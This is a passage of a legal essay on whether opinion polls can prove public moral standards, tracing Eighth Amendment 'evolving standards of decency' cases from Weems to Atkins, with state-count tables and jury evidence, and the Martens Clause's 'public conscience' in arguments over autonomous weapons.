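# Opinion Polls in Court as Evidence of Moral Standards, from the Death Penalty to Autonomous Weapons

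## Two legal tests that look to public morality

Some laws refer to a moral standard without defining it. The Eighth Amendment to the United States Constitution forbids "cruel and unusual punishments" but does not list them. The Martens Clause, a recurring provision in treaties on the conduct of war, protects people under "the dictates of public conscience" where no specific rule covers their case. None of those treaties specifies whose conscience counts or how to consult it. Before a court can apply such a text, someone has to prove what the standard is.

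Lawyers and campaigners have sometimes tried to prove public morality with opinion polls. In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), which ended the execution of people with intellectual disability, the U.S. Supreme Court majority cited polls as supporting evidence of American moral standards, over sharp dissents. Opponents of autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further action by a human operator, cite polls as evidence of the public conscience. Whether polls can serve as such evidence depends first on what each legal text requires, and the two requirements are rather different.

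### The Eighth Amendment

The Eighth Amendment forbids excessive bail, excessive fines, and cruel and unusual punishments. In the nineteenth century the Supreme Court discussed the last phrase mainly in terms of torture. In 1890, in a case about the electric chair, the justices wrote that punishments are cruel "when they involve torture or a lingering death". A judge who reads the phrase that way does not need to know what the public now thinks.

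In 1910, the U.S. Supreme Court read the ban on cruel and unusual punishment more broadly in *Weems v. United States*. The case came from the Philippines, then under American rule, where a Spanish penal code punished falsifying a public record with at least twelve years in irons at hard and painful labor. Justice Joseph McKenna, writing for the majority, argued that the people who demanded a bill of rights distrusted power in general and cannot have meant to ban only the cruelties of the Stuart kings. He wrote that a constitutional principle must be capable of "wider application than the mischief which gave it birth", and that the clause may "acquire meaning as public opinion becomes enlightened by a humane justice".

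The textbook chapter *Evolving Standards of Decency* credits *Weems* with introducing the idea that the ban must change as society's understanding of cruelty changes. McKenna was more guarded. He presented the idea as the opinion of "the learned commentators" and wrote that the clause "may be" progressive. He had just quoted the treatise writer Thomas Cooley, who doubted that a state could lawfully set up the whipping post and the pillory if it had revised its constitution after public opinion had banished them. For his own evidence, McKenna compared penalties and did not try to measure public opinion. A forger of United States securities in the same islands faced at most fifteen years, and a federal paymaster who underpaid a clerk and demanded a receipt for the full sum faced at most two. He also warned judges not to interfere lightly with a legislature's choice of punishment.

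The modern test takes its name from a phrase in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trop v. Dulles* (1958). In May 1944 an American private escaped from an army stockade in Casablanca. He was gone less than a day and was on his way back when he willingly got into an army truck. A court-martial convicted him of desertion, and in 1952 the government refused him a passport on the ground that he had lost his citizenship through the conviction and his dishonorable discharge. Chief Justice Earl Warren concluded that Congress could not take away citizenship as a punishment. He wrote that judges must read the Eighth Amendment in the light of "the evolving standards of decency that mark the progress of a maturing society".

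Only three other justices joined that opinion. Justice William Brennan cast the fifth vote on the ground that the law exceeded the powers of Congress, not on the Eighth Amendment, so the famous sentence lacked a majority. Warren relied on evidence of what governments enact, a United Nations survey of the nationality laws of 84 countries, of which only the Philippines and Turkey took away citizenship as a penalty for desertion. On the death penalty, he did appeal to something like popular feeling. He set it aside because, "in a day when it is still widely accepted", it could not offend the constitutional idea of cruelty. He cited no figures for that acceptance, but his reasoning means that public opinion can protect a punishment as well as condemn it.

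Four years later, in *Robinson v. California*, the Court applied the Amendment to the states, which run most of the American criminal justice system. From then on, courts could use a finding about society's standards to strike down state laws as well as federal ones.

Later majorities turned Warren's sentence into a two-step method, which the U.S. Supreme Court summarized in *Graham v. Florida*, a 2010 case about life sentences without parole for juveniles who had not killed anyone. The justices first look for a national consensus against the punishment in "objective indicia of society's standards". These are outward signs of what society accepts, mainly statutes and the sentences that juries and judges actually impose. The justices then exercise their own "independent judgment", guided by precedent and by their understanding of the Amendment's text, history, meaning and purpose.

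Each step addresses a problem with relying on the other alone. Judges who consulted only their own consciences could write their private morals into the Constitution, so the U.S. Supreme Court repeated in *Atkins* that the inquiry should rest on objective factors as far as possible and that legislation is the "clearest and most reliable" of them. But counting laws alone would let a majority define the limits of a right meant to restrain majorities, so in the second step the justices usually ask whether the punishment serves retribution or deterrence. In *Enmund v. Florida* (1982), for example, the state wanted to execute a man for two killings during a robbery, though he had neither committed nor intended the killings. The justices found that most legislatures that had recently considered the matter rejected such executions, then reasoned for themselves that killing him would not help to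 give a criminal his just deserts.

In *Atkins* the justices described this second step as a search for any reason to depart from "the judgment reached by the citizenry and its legislators". The word "citizenry" gives slight support for using polls, because if the judgment under review belongs to citizens as well as lawmakers, a survey of citizens at least looks relevant.

Not every justice has accepted the second step. In *Stanford v. Kentucky* (1989) Justice Antonin Scalia wrote, for a plurality, that the Court's task was to determine society's standards, "not what they should be, but what they are". The majorities in *Atkins* and in *Roper v. Simmons* (2005) returned to independent judgment. The Court never had to say which step prevails in a conflict, because the two led to the same result in every case from 1977 to 2010 in which it openly used both. A skeptic will suspect that the justices'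 own views shaped their reading of the consensus.

A test tied to present standards also fits awkwardly with the ordinary practice of following earlier decisions. *Eighth Amendment Stare Decisis* (2025) points out that the doctrine assumes the Amendment's meaning will change over time. How long the doctrine will last is uncertain. According to an essay in the Heritage Foundation's guide to the Constitution, the present Court has signaled that it would rely on the Amendment's "original and historical understanding".

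### The Martens Clause

The international counterpart began as a way to break a deadlock at the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, where delegates could not agree on how to treat civilians who take up arms against an occupying army. According to Ticehurst's *The Martens Clause and the Laws of Armed Conflict* (1997), the large military powers wanted to treat them as *francs-tireurs*, irregular fighters liable to execution, while smaller states wanted to treat them as lawful combatants. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) describes what happened next in *Article 62* (2017), one of its commentaries on the Geneva Conventions. The Belgian delegate proposed leaving the question out of the treaty. Fyodor Martens, the Russian delegate in the chair, then read out a declaration meant to prevent misunderstandings, and on that basis the delegates adopted the disputed articles unanimously.

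Part of Martens's declaration went into the preamble of the 1899 Hague Convention on land war. Under this passage, people in cases the treaty did not cover would keep the protection of the principles of international law until a more complete code existed. These principles result from the usages of civilized nations, "the laws of humanity" and "the requirements of the public conscience".

Long after the dispute over resistance fighters, versions of the Clause appeared in the four Geneva Conventions of 1949 and in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that extended the protection of war victims. Under Article 1(2) of the Protocol, international law still protects civilians and combatants where no agreement covers their case, through principles that come from custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Ticehurst notes that the drafters first put this provision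 in the preamble and then moved it into the body of the treaty. The International Court of Justice, the United Nations' court for disputes between states, treated the Clause as customary law in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons.

In a 2017 post on the ICRC's law blog, Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, sorted the competing interpretations of what the Clause does into narrow, moderate and broad.

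On the narrow reading, the Clause only reminds states that customary international law still binds them after they sign a treaty. Customary law consists of the rules that grow out of what states generally do and accept as law. Powerful states have tended to favor this reading. In the nuclear weapons case, the United Kingdom conceded that the lack of a treaty ban does not make a weapon lawful, but insisted that anyone who calls a weapon unlawful must point to a customary rule. Russia went further and called the Clause redundant, arguing that the treaties of 1949 and 1977 had supplied the complete code that Martens was waiting for. Judge Mohamed Shahabuddeen, dissenting in the same case, found it hard to see what the Clause could add if it only reminded states of rules that exist elsewhere.

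The moderate reading treats humanity and public conscience as aids to interpretation. Its clearest judicial statement is in the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal's *Kupreškić* judgment of 2000, which Meron (2000) quotes in a note in *The Martens Clause, Principles of Humanity, and Dictates of Public Conscience*. The judges denied that the two notions are "independent sources of international law", but held that a court must use them to define the scope of a rule of war that is "not sufficiently rigorous or precise". The rule of proportionality would be a natural candidate, because it forbids attacks that an attacker expects to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the military gain, and nobody has quantified "excessive".

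On the broad reading, public conscience can itself make a practice unlawful. Shahabuddeen supported this reading with an episode from the 1899 conference, when the Belgian delegate objected to certain draft provisions but voted for them after the conference adopted Martens's declaration. He argued that the vote makes sense only if the declaration gave some protection of its own. Ticehurst adds the policy argument that states that own a weapon can block a ban on it if law depends on state consent, while an appeal to public conscience gives smaller states and private individuals some influence. The United States made much the same point about consent when it told the court that no custom could arise over the objection of the nuclear powers. The international lawyer Christopher Greenwood objected to the broad reading on the ground that public conscience is "too vague a concept" to support a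 separate rule. The Lieber Institute's *Study 2.0 Featuring the Martens Clause* similarly argues that those who treat the Clause as a rule in its own right seldom say precisely what the rule contains.

When Human Rights Watch published its report *Losing Humanity* in 2012, no treaty dealt specifically with autonomous weapons, and the states best placed to build them could decline to sign one. The Clause exists for cases that treaties do not cover. Even the ICRC, which avoids choosing among the more ambitious interpretations, takes it to confirm that the principles of humanitarian law apply to new technology. But banning a weapon because the public abhors it goes much further. As Sparrow observes, the claim that the Clause supports a prohibition depends on the broad reading.

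### Where a poll could count

Under the narrow reading, a poll gives a court no relevant evidence, because custom consists of the conduct and legal convictions of states, and a survey of private citizens measures neither. Under the broad reading, the lawfulness of a weapon may depend on what the public conscience dictates, so somebody has to establish that as a fact, and asking the public is an obvious way to try. Under the moderate reading, a poll might help a court interpret an imprecise rule but could not create a new one. Sparrow says only that "perhaps" this reading calls for separate proof of what conscience dictates.

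The ICRC records another view, that a strong demand of conscience reduces the amount of state practice needed to form a customary rule. On this view, conscience matters as a sign of *opinio juris*, states' belief that the law requires something of them. Polls of citizens are at best indirect evidence of that belief.

The broad reading does not guarantee that a court will consider polls either. Shahabuddeen wanted authoritative sources and looked to resolutions of the United Nations General Assembly. In *Challenges in Identifying Binding Martens Clause Rules*, Smith (2019) sees potential for the Clause to turn "popular sentiment" into legal protection in civil wars, but finds it problematic to identify rules this way.

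### Three claims behind an argument from polls

A person who offers a poll as proof of what the law forbids usually makes three claims. They need separate names because evidence for one often does not support another.

The *survey claim* is that the poll shows what people think. Whether it is true depends on the sample, the wording of the questions and how much the respondents understood. Sparrow doubts the claim for autonomous weapons because the relevant public is the whole world, no one has a reliable way to sample it, and answers change with the wording of the question (a framing effect).

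The *moral claim* is that public opinion shows what is right. Better sampling cannot establish this, because even a perfect survey of a prejudiced population would only measure its prejudice accurately.

The *legal claim* is that the law makes what people think relevant. It depends on what a legal text means, and it can be true even where the moral claim is false. When a company sues over a rival's similar brand name, for example, the judge wants to know whether shoppers confuse the two, so the shoppers' beliefs matter even if they are mistaken.

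The justices in the Eighth Amendment cases have disagreed about why, and how much, society's moral standards should count. In *Stanford*, Scalia made a purely legal claim, that the Constitution refers to society's standards and judges should report them whether they are good or bad. McKenna's word "enlightened" and Warren's "maturing" suggest instead that public opinion deserves weight because it improves. A justice who exercises independent judgment treats society's view as relevant but not as decisive about what is right.

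The moral claim is harder to leave out under the Martens Clause, because a conscience, unlike a majority preference, is supposed to be a guide to right and wrong. Sparrow therefore distinguishes "the conscience of the public", a mere sum of opinions, from "the public conscience", which he thinks emerges from open deliberation. The legal claim is also far less secure here than in the American cases. Even if campaigners commissioned a flawless global survey and persuaded everyone that its respondents had judged wisely, a government lawyer could still demand, as the United Kingdom did in the nuclear weapons case, that they point to a customary rule.

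## Statutes and jury verdicts as evidence of a national consensus

Justices who look for a national consensus have relied mostly on statutes and jury verdicts. In *Atkins*, the Supreme Court called legislation the "clearest and most reliable" evidence of present values, repeating a phrase from *Penry v. Lynaugh* (1989), in which it declined to stop states from executing people with intellectual disability. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, who wrote *Penry*, did not explain why legislation ranks first, but Chief Justice William Rehnquist did in his *Atkins* dissent. He argued that legislatures in a democracy exist to respond to the people's will, and so to their moral values, and that choosing punishments is their job. Scalia, dissenting in the same case, added that justices will "rarely if ever" have a better sense than elected representatives of how American views have changed.

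Statutes have a practical advantage too, since a judge can look one up and read its date. Some can also be traced to public feeling. In June 1986 Georgia was about to execute Jerome Bowden, a murderer with an IQ of 65. The parole board granted a stay after public protests, but lifted it after deciding that he understood his crime and his punishment. The state executed him the next day. The public reaction apparently led Georgia to pass the first state ban on executing people with intellectual disabilities, as the U.S. Supreme Court recounted in *Atkins*.

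The lack of a statute is harder to interpret. New Hampshire and New Jersey still authorized the death penalty in 2002 but had executed nobody in decades, so their legislators had little reason to exempt people with intellectual disabilities. In Texas, both houses unanimously passed a ban on executing them in 2001, but Governor Rick Perry vetoed it over a procedural flaw and said Texas did not execute such people anyway. A tally of statutes counts all three states as accepting these executions.

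Verdicts partly make up for this, because they show how people use a law. Amar and Amar (2002) point out in *Eighth Amendment Mathematics (Part One)* that American laws allow judges to jail jaywalkers, yet jail for jaywalking is surely unusual. In *Gregg v. Georgia* (1976), which upheld the death penalty for murder, three justices called the jury "a significant and reliable objective index of contemporary values" because it is so directly involved in the case. Rehnquist gave verdicts less weight than statutes, but he wanted courts to use only these two sources, which would have excluded the polls and the other material in the *Atkins* majority's footnote 21.

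### The counts from *Coker* to *Graham*

The modern counts begin with *Furman v. Georgia* (1972), in which the Court struck down most of the country's death penalty laws, partly because states imposed the sentence haphazardly. Legislatures then had to decide again which crimes, if any, deserved death, and 35 states promptly restored the penalty for at least some crimes.

*Coker v. Georgia* (1977) concerned an escaped prisoner whom a Georgia jury had sentenced to death for raping a woman. Before *Furman*, 16 states had allowed the death penalty for rape. Only three of them restored it for the rape of an adult, and two of those dropped it when they had to rewrite their laws again, which left Georgia alone. Eleven of the 16 states had responded to *Furman* with laws that arguably made death mandatory, and Georgia's lawyers replied that legislators there may have left out rape because they did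 not want to execute every rapist. Justice Byron White, writing for a plurality of the Supreme Court, granted that the argument had some force. But he pointed out that four of the 16 states had dropped the death penalty for rape without adopting mandatory laws, and that six of the eleven had since revised their laws without restoring it.

White wrote again for the majority in the Supreme Court's *Enmund v. Florida* (1982), the case of the robber who had neither killed nor intended to kill. This time the laws were much less uniform. Of the 36 state and federal jurisdictions with the death penalty, eight allowed it merely for taking part in a robbery in which someone else killed. Nine more allowed it if the prosecution proved further aggravating circumstances. White wrote that even with those nine, only about a third of American jurisdictions would ever permit such an execution. The 17 jurisdictions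 were a third of all 51, counting the 50 states and the federal government, but 47 percent of the 36 with the death penalty, which White had started from.

O'Connor, dissenting, counted 20 states in the category where White counted eight. She classified 11 of the additional states by the sections of their codes that defined capital murder, while White also read the sections on sentencing. The count therefore depended on which parts of a criminal code a justice thought relevant.

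The table below shows the percentage of states that forbade each punishment, both among death-penalty states and among all states. The majority in a given case usually reported only one of the two percentages.

| Case and punishment | Death-penalty states that forbade it | All states that forbade it | Verdicts, sentences or executions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Coker* (1977): death for raping an adult woman | All but 1 | 49 of 50 (98%) | 6 death sentences in 63 Georgia cases | Struck down |
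| *Enmund* (1982): death for an accomplice who neither killed nor meant to | 28 of 36 (78%), or 19 of 36 (53%) | 43 of 51 (84%), or 34 of 51 (67%) | 6 of 362 executions since 1954 | Struck down |
| *Penry* (1989): death for people with intellectual disability | 2 of 36 (6%) | 16 of 50 (32%) | No jury evidence offered | Upheld |
| *Stanford* (1989): death for crimes committed at 16 | 15 of 37 (41%) | 29 of 50 (58%) | 15 of 2,106 death sentences, 1982–88 (age 16 or under) | Upheld |
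| *Stanford* (1989): death for crimes committed at 17 | 12 of 37 (32%) | 26 of 50 (52%) | 30 of the same 2,106 | Upheld |
| *Atkins* (2002): death for people with intellectual disability | 18 of 38 (47%) | 30 of 50 (60%) | 5 states had executed someone with a known IQ under 70 since *Penry* | Struck down |
| *Roper* (2005): death for crimes committed under 18 | 18 of 38 (47%) | 30 of 50 (60%) | 6 states had executed juvenile offenders since *Stanford* | Struck down |
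| *Kennedy v. Louisiana* (2008): death for raping a child | 30 of 36 (83%) | 44 of 50 (88%) | No execution for rape since 1964 | Struck down |
| *Graham* (2010): life without parole for juveniles who had not killed | Does not apply | 13 of 50 (26%) | 123 prisoners, 77 of them in Florida | Struck down |

The *Enmund* figures count the federal government as a jurisdiction, and the second figure in each pair treats the nine disputed states as allowing the punishment. In *Stanford*, Scalia counted 37 states with the death penalty and 14 without, which adds up to 51, one too many. In his later *Atkins* dissent, he used 36 instead of 37.

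No fixed threshold separates the punishments the Court upheld from those it struck down. Counting all states, 29 rejected the executions of 16-year-old offenders that the Court upheld in *Stanford*, and 30 rejected the executions it struck down in *Atkins*. In *Tison v. Arizona* (1987), the justices upheld the death penalty for accomplices who played a major part in a deadly felony with reckless indifference to life, although 30 percent of death-penalty states rejected it. In *Graham*, they struck down a sentence that only 26 percent of states rejected. Ryan, in *Does the Eighth Amendment Punishments Clause Prohibit Only Punishments That Are Both Cruel and Unusual?* (2010), argues that the justices present the tally as neutral while covertly adding their own views of what is cruel. The table shows what we would expect if Ryan were right, but it doesn't prove the claim, because each case also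 involved other evidence.

*Graham* is the hardest case to reconcile with the idea that legislation is the best evidence of consensus. Thirty-seven states allowed life without parole for juveniles who had not killed, but the majority found a national consensus against it because hardly anyone was serving such a sentence. The majority found only 46 such prisoners outside Florida, in ten states. It also discounted many of the statutes, reasoning that a state that lets prosecutors try teenagers as adults exposes them to adult penalties, but its legislators may never have considered this one.

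Scalia had scorned the same argument 21 years earlier, in *Stanford v. Kentucky*. The dissenters in that case declined to count 19 states as supporters of executing juveniles, because those states had set no minimum age for the death penalty and only allowed courts to sentence 16- and 17-year-olds as adults. Scalia replied that merely describing this position was "adequate response". The argument seems fair, at least as a reason for caution, but it makes the statutes much less "objective", since a judge has to decide which laws legislators really meant.

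The count in *Kennedy v. Louisiana* seemed to show stronger agreement, with 44 states not allowing execution for raping a child, but it was incomplete. Congress had made child rape a capital crime under military law in 2006, and neither the lawyers nor the justices noticed until after the decision. The Court then refused to rehear the case. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting from the original decision, raised the deeper problem that many legislators had believed *Coker* already ruled out the death penalty for any rape, so their failure to enact it revealed little about their morals. Several states have since passed laws allowing the death penalty for child rape to bring the question back to the Court. Alito's point applies to any later count on a question close to one the justices have already decided, because some of the apparent agreement may come from legislators following the earlier ruling.

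### Four ways to count the states in *Atkins*

Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the majority in *Atkins*, listed 18 states that kept the death penalty but exempted people with intellectual disability. These were 47 percent of the 38 states with the death penalty, and Scalia asked how less than half could amount to a consensus. Adding the 12 states without the death penalty brings the number that forbade these executions to 30 of 50, or 60 percent. Stevens never stated that total, but Amar and Amar infer it from his reasoning and note that he quoted the passage in *Penry* where O'Connor had added the abolitionist states to hers. The majority in *Stanford*, decided the same day as *Penry*, left those states out.

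In *Stanford*, Scalia had defended leaving out states without the death penalty. He compared counting them to citing states that ban all gambling as evidence of a national consensus that betting on cockfights is inhumane. The Supreme Court majority was asking whether Americans thought young offenders should be exempt from a penalty that others faced, and a state with no death penalty had never considered that question.

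Amar and Amar find the analogy odd. People oppose gambling for reasons that have nothing to do with birds, whereas someone who thinks it wrong to execute any murderer will normally think it wrong, and probably worse, to execute one with an intellectual disability. Amar and Amar imagine a country in which 47 states have abolished the death penalty and two of the other three execute people with low IQs. Such executions would be about as unusual as a punishment can be, yet by Scalia's method two-thirds of the relevant states would support them. And if an abolitionist state brought back the death penalty only for criminal masterminds with genius IQs, Scalia would have to start counting it as a state that protects people with intellectual disability, even though its law had become harsher.

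Amar and Amar have the stronger argument if the question is whether a punishment is unusual in the United States. But Stevens also used the statutes to conclude that American society regards offenders with intellectual disability as "categorically less culpable than the average criminal". Only the 18 states that distinguished between offenders had expressed a view on that, since a state may abolish the death penalty for unrelated reasons, such as that courts make mistakes or that the state should not kill anyone. Stevens needed the abolitionist states to reach a majority, but their laws did not support his conclusion about culpability.

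Scalia also proposed counting far fewer states. Eleven of the 18 laws applied only to future cases, so those states could still execute some people with intellectual disability, including prisoners already on death row. That left seven of 38 states, or 18 percent, that rejected every such execution. Using this figure assumes that a state condemns a practice only if it rejects it without exception. That standard is strict, because legislators often leave old sentences alone to avoid reopening finished cases. It has some merit, though, because a legislature that found these executions intolerable might be expected to stop the ones already scheduled.

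Finally, Scalia counted people instead of states. The death-penalty states that exempted people with intellectual disability held 44 percent of the population of all death-penalty states. He offered this number mainly to ridicule Stevens, who had cited the large majorities by which legislatures had passed the bans. Scalia argued that if the size of a vote matters, so does the number of people the legislators represent, and he thought the whole exercise absurd. In his view, the Eighth Amendment called for agreement among the states as sovereign members of the Union, "not a nose count of Americans for and against".

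Amar and Amar reply that the words "cruel and unusual" come from the English Bill of Rights of 1689, which had nothing to do with American states. The 41 smallest states could all ban a punishment while it remained common in the other nine, where more than half of Americans lived. But counting people would not have saved Stevens's argument, since they estimate that the 30 states held less than 60 percent of the country's population. They concede that the dissenters had a powerful point in asking whether so small a majority is enough. Amar and Amar think the size of the legislative votes is relevant but want judges to treat it with care, since a lawmaker who knows that a bill will pass anyway may vote for it insincerely. Scalia's rule that only states count would also exclude opinion polls, because they count people.

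### The direction of change

Stevens seems to have known that 18 states were not many, since he wrote that their number mattered less than "the consistency of the direction of change". In 1989, two death-penalty states had enacted an exemption. By 2002, 18 had done so, no state had repealed one, and bills had passed at least one house in several others. Stevens thought the trend especially significant because voters generally like laws against crime far more than laws that protect violent criminals.

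Scalia asked, "But in what other direction could we possibly see change?" Fourteen years earlier, every death-penalty state had allowed these executions, so the first change could only be toward exemption. He said the evidence amounted to the "unimpressive observation" that no state had yet undone its law, when the oldest was 14 years old. Five of the 18 laws had passed only the previous year, and few states could have learned whether theirs worked.

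Amar and Amar (2002), in *Eighth Amendment Mathematics (Part Two)*, answer that Scalia again forgot the abolitionist states. There were 14 of them in 1989, and that number could fall, as it later did. New York, for instance, brought back the death penalty in 1995. If its new law had not included an exemption, the total number of states that forbade these executions would have dropped by one. The law did include an exemption, and the total rose from 16 to 30 over the period. They also think new laws may be better evidence than old ones, because a statute that nobody has reconsidered for decades may reflect only inertia.

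Even among the death-penalty states, Scalia's reply explains only the direction of the change, not its speed. The sixteen additional states could have done nothing, as most did on the related question of the minimum age for execution. Stevens pointed out in a footnote that apparently only two legislatures had raised that age after *Stanford*, which was decided on the same day as *Penry*. This is the nearest thing in the case to a controlled comparison, because the country, the 13 years and the political risk of leniency toward murderers were the same. It suggests that opinion on intellectual disability really had shifted.

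Three years later, in *Roper v. Simmons*, the Supreme Court gave up the comparison and forbade the execution of anyone who was under 18 at the time of the crime. Five states had abandoned the practice since *Stanford*, four by legislation and one through its courts. Justice Anthony Kennedy, who wrote for the majority, admitted that this change was slower than the one before *Atkins* but still found it significant. In *Kennedy v. Louisiana* he considered a trend in the opposite direction. Louisiana had made the rape of a child a capital crime in 1995, and five more states had followed by 2007. He judged this change too small to matter, though it was also consistent. So far, only trends toward leniency have helped the side that relied on them, although few states had joined the trend in the Louisiana case.

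A trend can also reverse, as O'Connor had warned in *Thompson v. Oklahoma* (1988), a case about a killer who was 15 at the time of the crime. Scalia quoted that warning at length against the majority she had now joined. Michigan became the first state to abolish the death penalty in 1846, and other states followed. Executions fell steeply after the Second World War and stopped for several years from 1968. A judge who looked at those figures in 1972 might well have concluded that Americans had rejected the death penalty. O'Connor wrote that "we now know" this would have been a mistake, because legislatures soon revived the penalty. If the Court had announced such a consensus in 1972, they very likely could not have done so, and the mistake would have stayed "frozen into constitutional law".

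Her example is persuasive because later legislation tested the mistaken inference. *Furman* had left legislatures room to write new laws, and 35 states did so. *Atkins* left no such room on its central question, so Americans who changed their minds could not show it by passing an enforceable statute. Amar and Amar accept this but observe that Scalia's own method has the same flaw. He too would strike down a punishment that nearly every state had rejected for decades, and after that no state could bring it back. They propose that judges accept other signs of changed opinion, such as nonbinding resolutions, statutes with delayed effective dates, and even the polls that Scalia dismissed.

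### What verdicts can show

Jurors in a death penalty case hear both sides present evidence about one crime and one defendant, then decide whether the defendant will die. Legislators vote on a category of cases and may never see an actual one. A verdict is therefore good evidence of what some citizens do when the choice is real and they know the facts. But the Supreme Court plurality noted in *Coker* that a jury's judgment is meaningful only where the law leaves it an appropriate measure of discretion, so a death sentence under a mandatory law is weak evidence of the jurors' values.

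Jury verdicts can support more than one interpretation, even when jurors are free to choose the sentence. Georgia's highest court had reviewed 63 rape cases since 1973, and juries had imposed death in six. White concluded that at least nine juries in ten had rejected the penalty. Georgia argued that jurors were reserving it for the worst rapes. Justice Lewis Powell partly agreed with Georgia and thought that a closer study might find juries willing to impose death for an outrageous rape that did serious, lasting harm.

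Scalia generalized this objection in *Stanford*. He wrote that the considerations that lead some people to believe juveniles should never be executed probably lead prosecutors and jurors to believe they rarely should be. Juries that judged each case on its merits would then sentence few juveniles to death. Juveniles also commit a much smaller share of capital crimes than adults do, so they would receive few death sentences even from juries that ignored their age. To tell whether juries were reluctant to sentence juveniles to death or just saw few juvenile cases, a court would need to know how often they chose death for juveniles and for adults convicted of comparable murders. It could not calculate those rates from the 2,106 death sentences in the record, which left out the defendants whom juries had spared.

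The figures in *Enmund* had the same gap. Of 362 people executed for homicide since 1954, six were accomplices who had not carried out the killing, and all six were executed in 1955. In October 1981, only three prisoners on death row, including Enmund, had been absent from the killing and had not been found by a court to have ordered or planned it. O'Connor objected that nobody knew how often prosecutors had sought death in such cases. White doubted that anyone could find out, and answered that if prosecutors seldom sought it, this would suggest they thought the penalty excessive. That is plausible, but a prosecutor may also hold back because a case is weak or because an accomplice will testify in return for a lighter sentence. In *Atkins* the prosecution let the defendant's partner plead guilty to a lesser charge in exchange for his testimony, so no jury considered whether the partner should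 die.

White cited better evidence in a footnote, a 1966 study in which Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel examined 111 cases where the defendant was guilty of a capital crime. When the judge favored death and the jury did not, the most common reason was that the defendant was an accomplice or that the killing happened during another felony. The judge and jury in each case saw the same defendant and evidence, so differences between cases could not explain their disagreement.

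Nobody had comparable figures for people with intellectual disability. The majority in *Atkins* relied on how few states had executed such prisoners. Scalia cited a list that seemed to show more, with 35 executions of allegedly disabled prisoners in 12 states between 1984 and 2000. He added that such executions would be uncommon in any event, because people with intellectual disability make up only 1 to 3 percent of the population and the Court had already required juries to consider the disability as a reason for mercy. Rehnquist mentioned an estimate that as many as 10 percent of death row prisoners had an intellectual disability, and inferred that juries were not especially reluctant to sentence them to death. But that share depends as much on who commits capital murder, and who gets caught, as on what juries think. Rehnquist's firmer argument was that the prisoner had the burden of proving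 a consensus, and so lost if the statistics did not exist.

Capital juries are also unrepresentative of the public. Since *Witherspoon v. Illinois* (1968), courts have let prosecutors remove people who could never vote for death, and later decisions widened the exclusion. Raeker-Jordan (2006), in *Parsing Personal Predilections*, argues that the Court's own rulings have rigged the evidence in other ways too. Prosecutors may present testimony about the suffering of the victim's family, and judges may tell jurors not to be influenced by sympathy. Both make a death sentence more likely, and the justices then treat the resulting sentences as a measure of what society accepts.

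If that is right, a death verdict is weak evidence that the public approves of a punishment. A refusal to impose death is stronger evidence of opposition, because the court had screened the jurors for their willingness to impose it. But a refusal may make opposition look greater than it is, since most states require a unanimous jury for a death sentence, and a single holdout can produce a life sentence that the other eleven jurors did not want.

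Daryl Atkins's case shows how little a verdict reveals about society's standards. Two Virginia juries heard a psychologist testify that Atkins had an intellectual disability and an IQ of 59. At the second hearing, the state's expert testified that Atkins was of at least average intelligence. Both juries chose death. The jurors may have thought it acceptable to execute a man with an intellectual disability, or they may have believed the state's expert. The verdict form did not record their reason.

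## The opinion polls in Atkins v. Virginia

By 1986, pollsters were asking whether a state should execute a murderer who has an intellectual disability, a question that Atkins's jurors never had to answer separately. *Capital Punishment and Contemporary Values* traces the justices' close attention to death penalty polls back to 1968. That year, in *Witherspoon*, a case about removing jurors who could never vote for death, they noted that support for capital punishment had fallen from 51 percent of Americans in 1960 to 42 percent in 1966. In *Gregg*, Stevens and the two other justices who called the jury an index of contemporary values also cited polls from 1972 and 1973, in which 57 and 59 percent favored the death penalty.

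Lawyers for Johnny Paul Penry relied more heavily on polls in 1989. Penry was a Texas prisoner whose mental age one of his experts put at six and a half. His lawyers had to show a national consensus against executing people with intellectual disabilities when only Georgia had a ban in force. They had no figures on juries or prosecutors, so they pointed to surveys, three of which O'Connor described in the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Penry v. Lynaugh*. In Florida, 71 percent opposed such executions and 12 percent favored them. In Georgia, 66 percent were opposed, 17 percent were in favor, and 16 percent thought it depended on how severe the disability was. In Texas, 73 percent were opposed, although 86 percent supported the death penalty in general. At least 59 percent of the Texas respondents, and more than two-thirds of the death penalty's supporters there, must therefore have supported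 the death penalty but opposed these executions.

O'Connor did not dispute the numbers. She replied that the feeling in such polls "may ultimately find expression in legislation", and that legislation was evidence the Court could rely on. In effect she treated the polls as a forecast of legislation, and they were fairly accurate. Georgia already had a ban, and in 2001 Florida passed one and the Texas legislature approved one, which the governor vetoed. But Florida's ban came fifteen years after the 1986 poll that found majority support for it.

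On the same day as *Penry*, Scalia, writing for a Supreme Court plurality, rejected polls altogether in *Stanford*. Two prisoners who had killed at 16 and 17 had offered surveys along with the positions of interest groups and professional associations, but he declined to "rest constitutional law upon such uncertain foundations". He thought a consensus broad and lasting enough to justify a permanent ban must appear in "operative acts", meaning the laws the people have approved and how those laws work in practice. According to the Court's official summary, Rehnquist, White and Kennedy joined this passage. O'Connor voted to uphold the death sentences but did not join it, so no majority had ruled polls out.

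### Footnote 21

The polls in *Atkins* reached the justices through briefs written for an earlier case. The Court had first agreed to reconsider *Penry* in the case of a North Carolina prisoner named McCarver, but it dismissed that case in 2001 after North Carolina banned the execution of people with intellectual disabilities. Several groups had already filed amicus briefs for McCarver, which are written arguments from people who are not parties to a case. In December 2001 the Court agreed to consider those briefs in support of Atkins. One came from the American Association on Mental Retardation, the country's oldest and largest organization of professionals in the field. James Ellis, the first lawyer named on that brief, later argued Atkins's case. The brief listed polls in an appendix, so Virginia's lawyers never had a chance to cross-examine a pollster.

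Stevens used the list in footnote 21, after concluding in the main text, from the statutes and the rarity of executions, that a national consensus had developed. In the footnote he offered "additional evidence" that this legislative judgment reflected a wider one. He cited the official positions of expert organizations, including the American Psychological Association, and a brief in which Christian, Jewish, Muslim and Buddhist representatives who disagreed about the death penalty agreed that executing people with intellectual disability "cannot be morally justified". He added, from a European Union brief, that the world community overwhelmingly disapproved of the practice. Finally, he wrote that the polls showed a widespread consensus that such executions are wrong, "even [among] those who support the death penalty", citing a *New York Times* article and the appendix to the association's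 brief.

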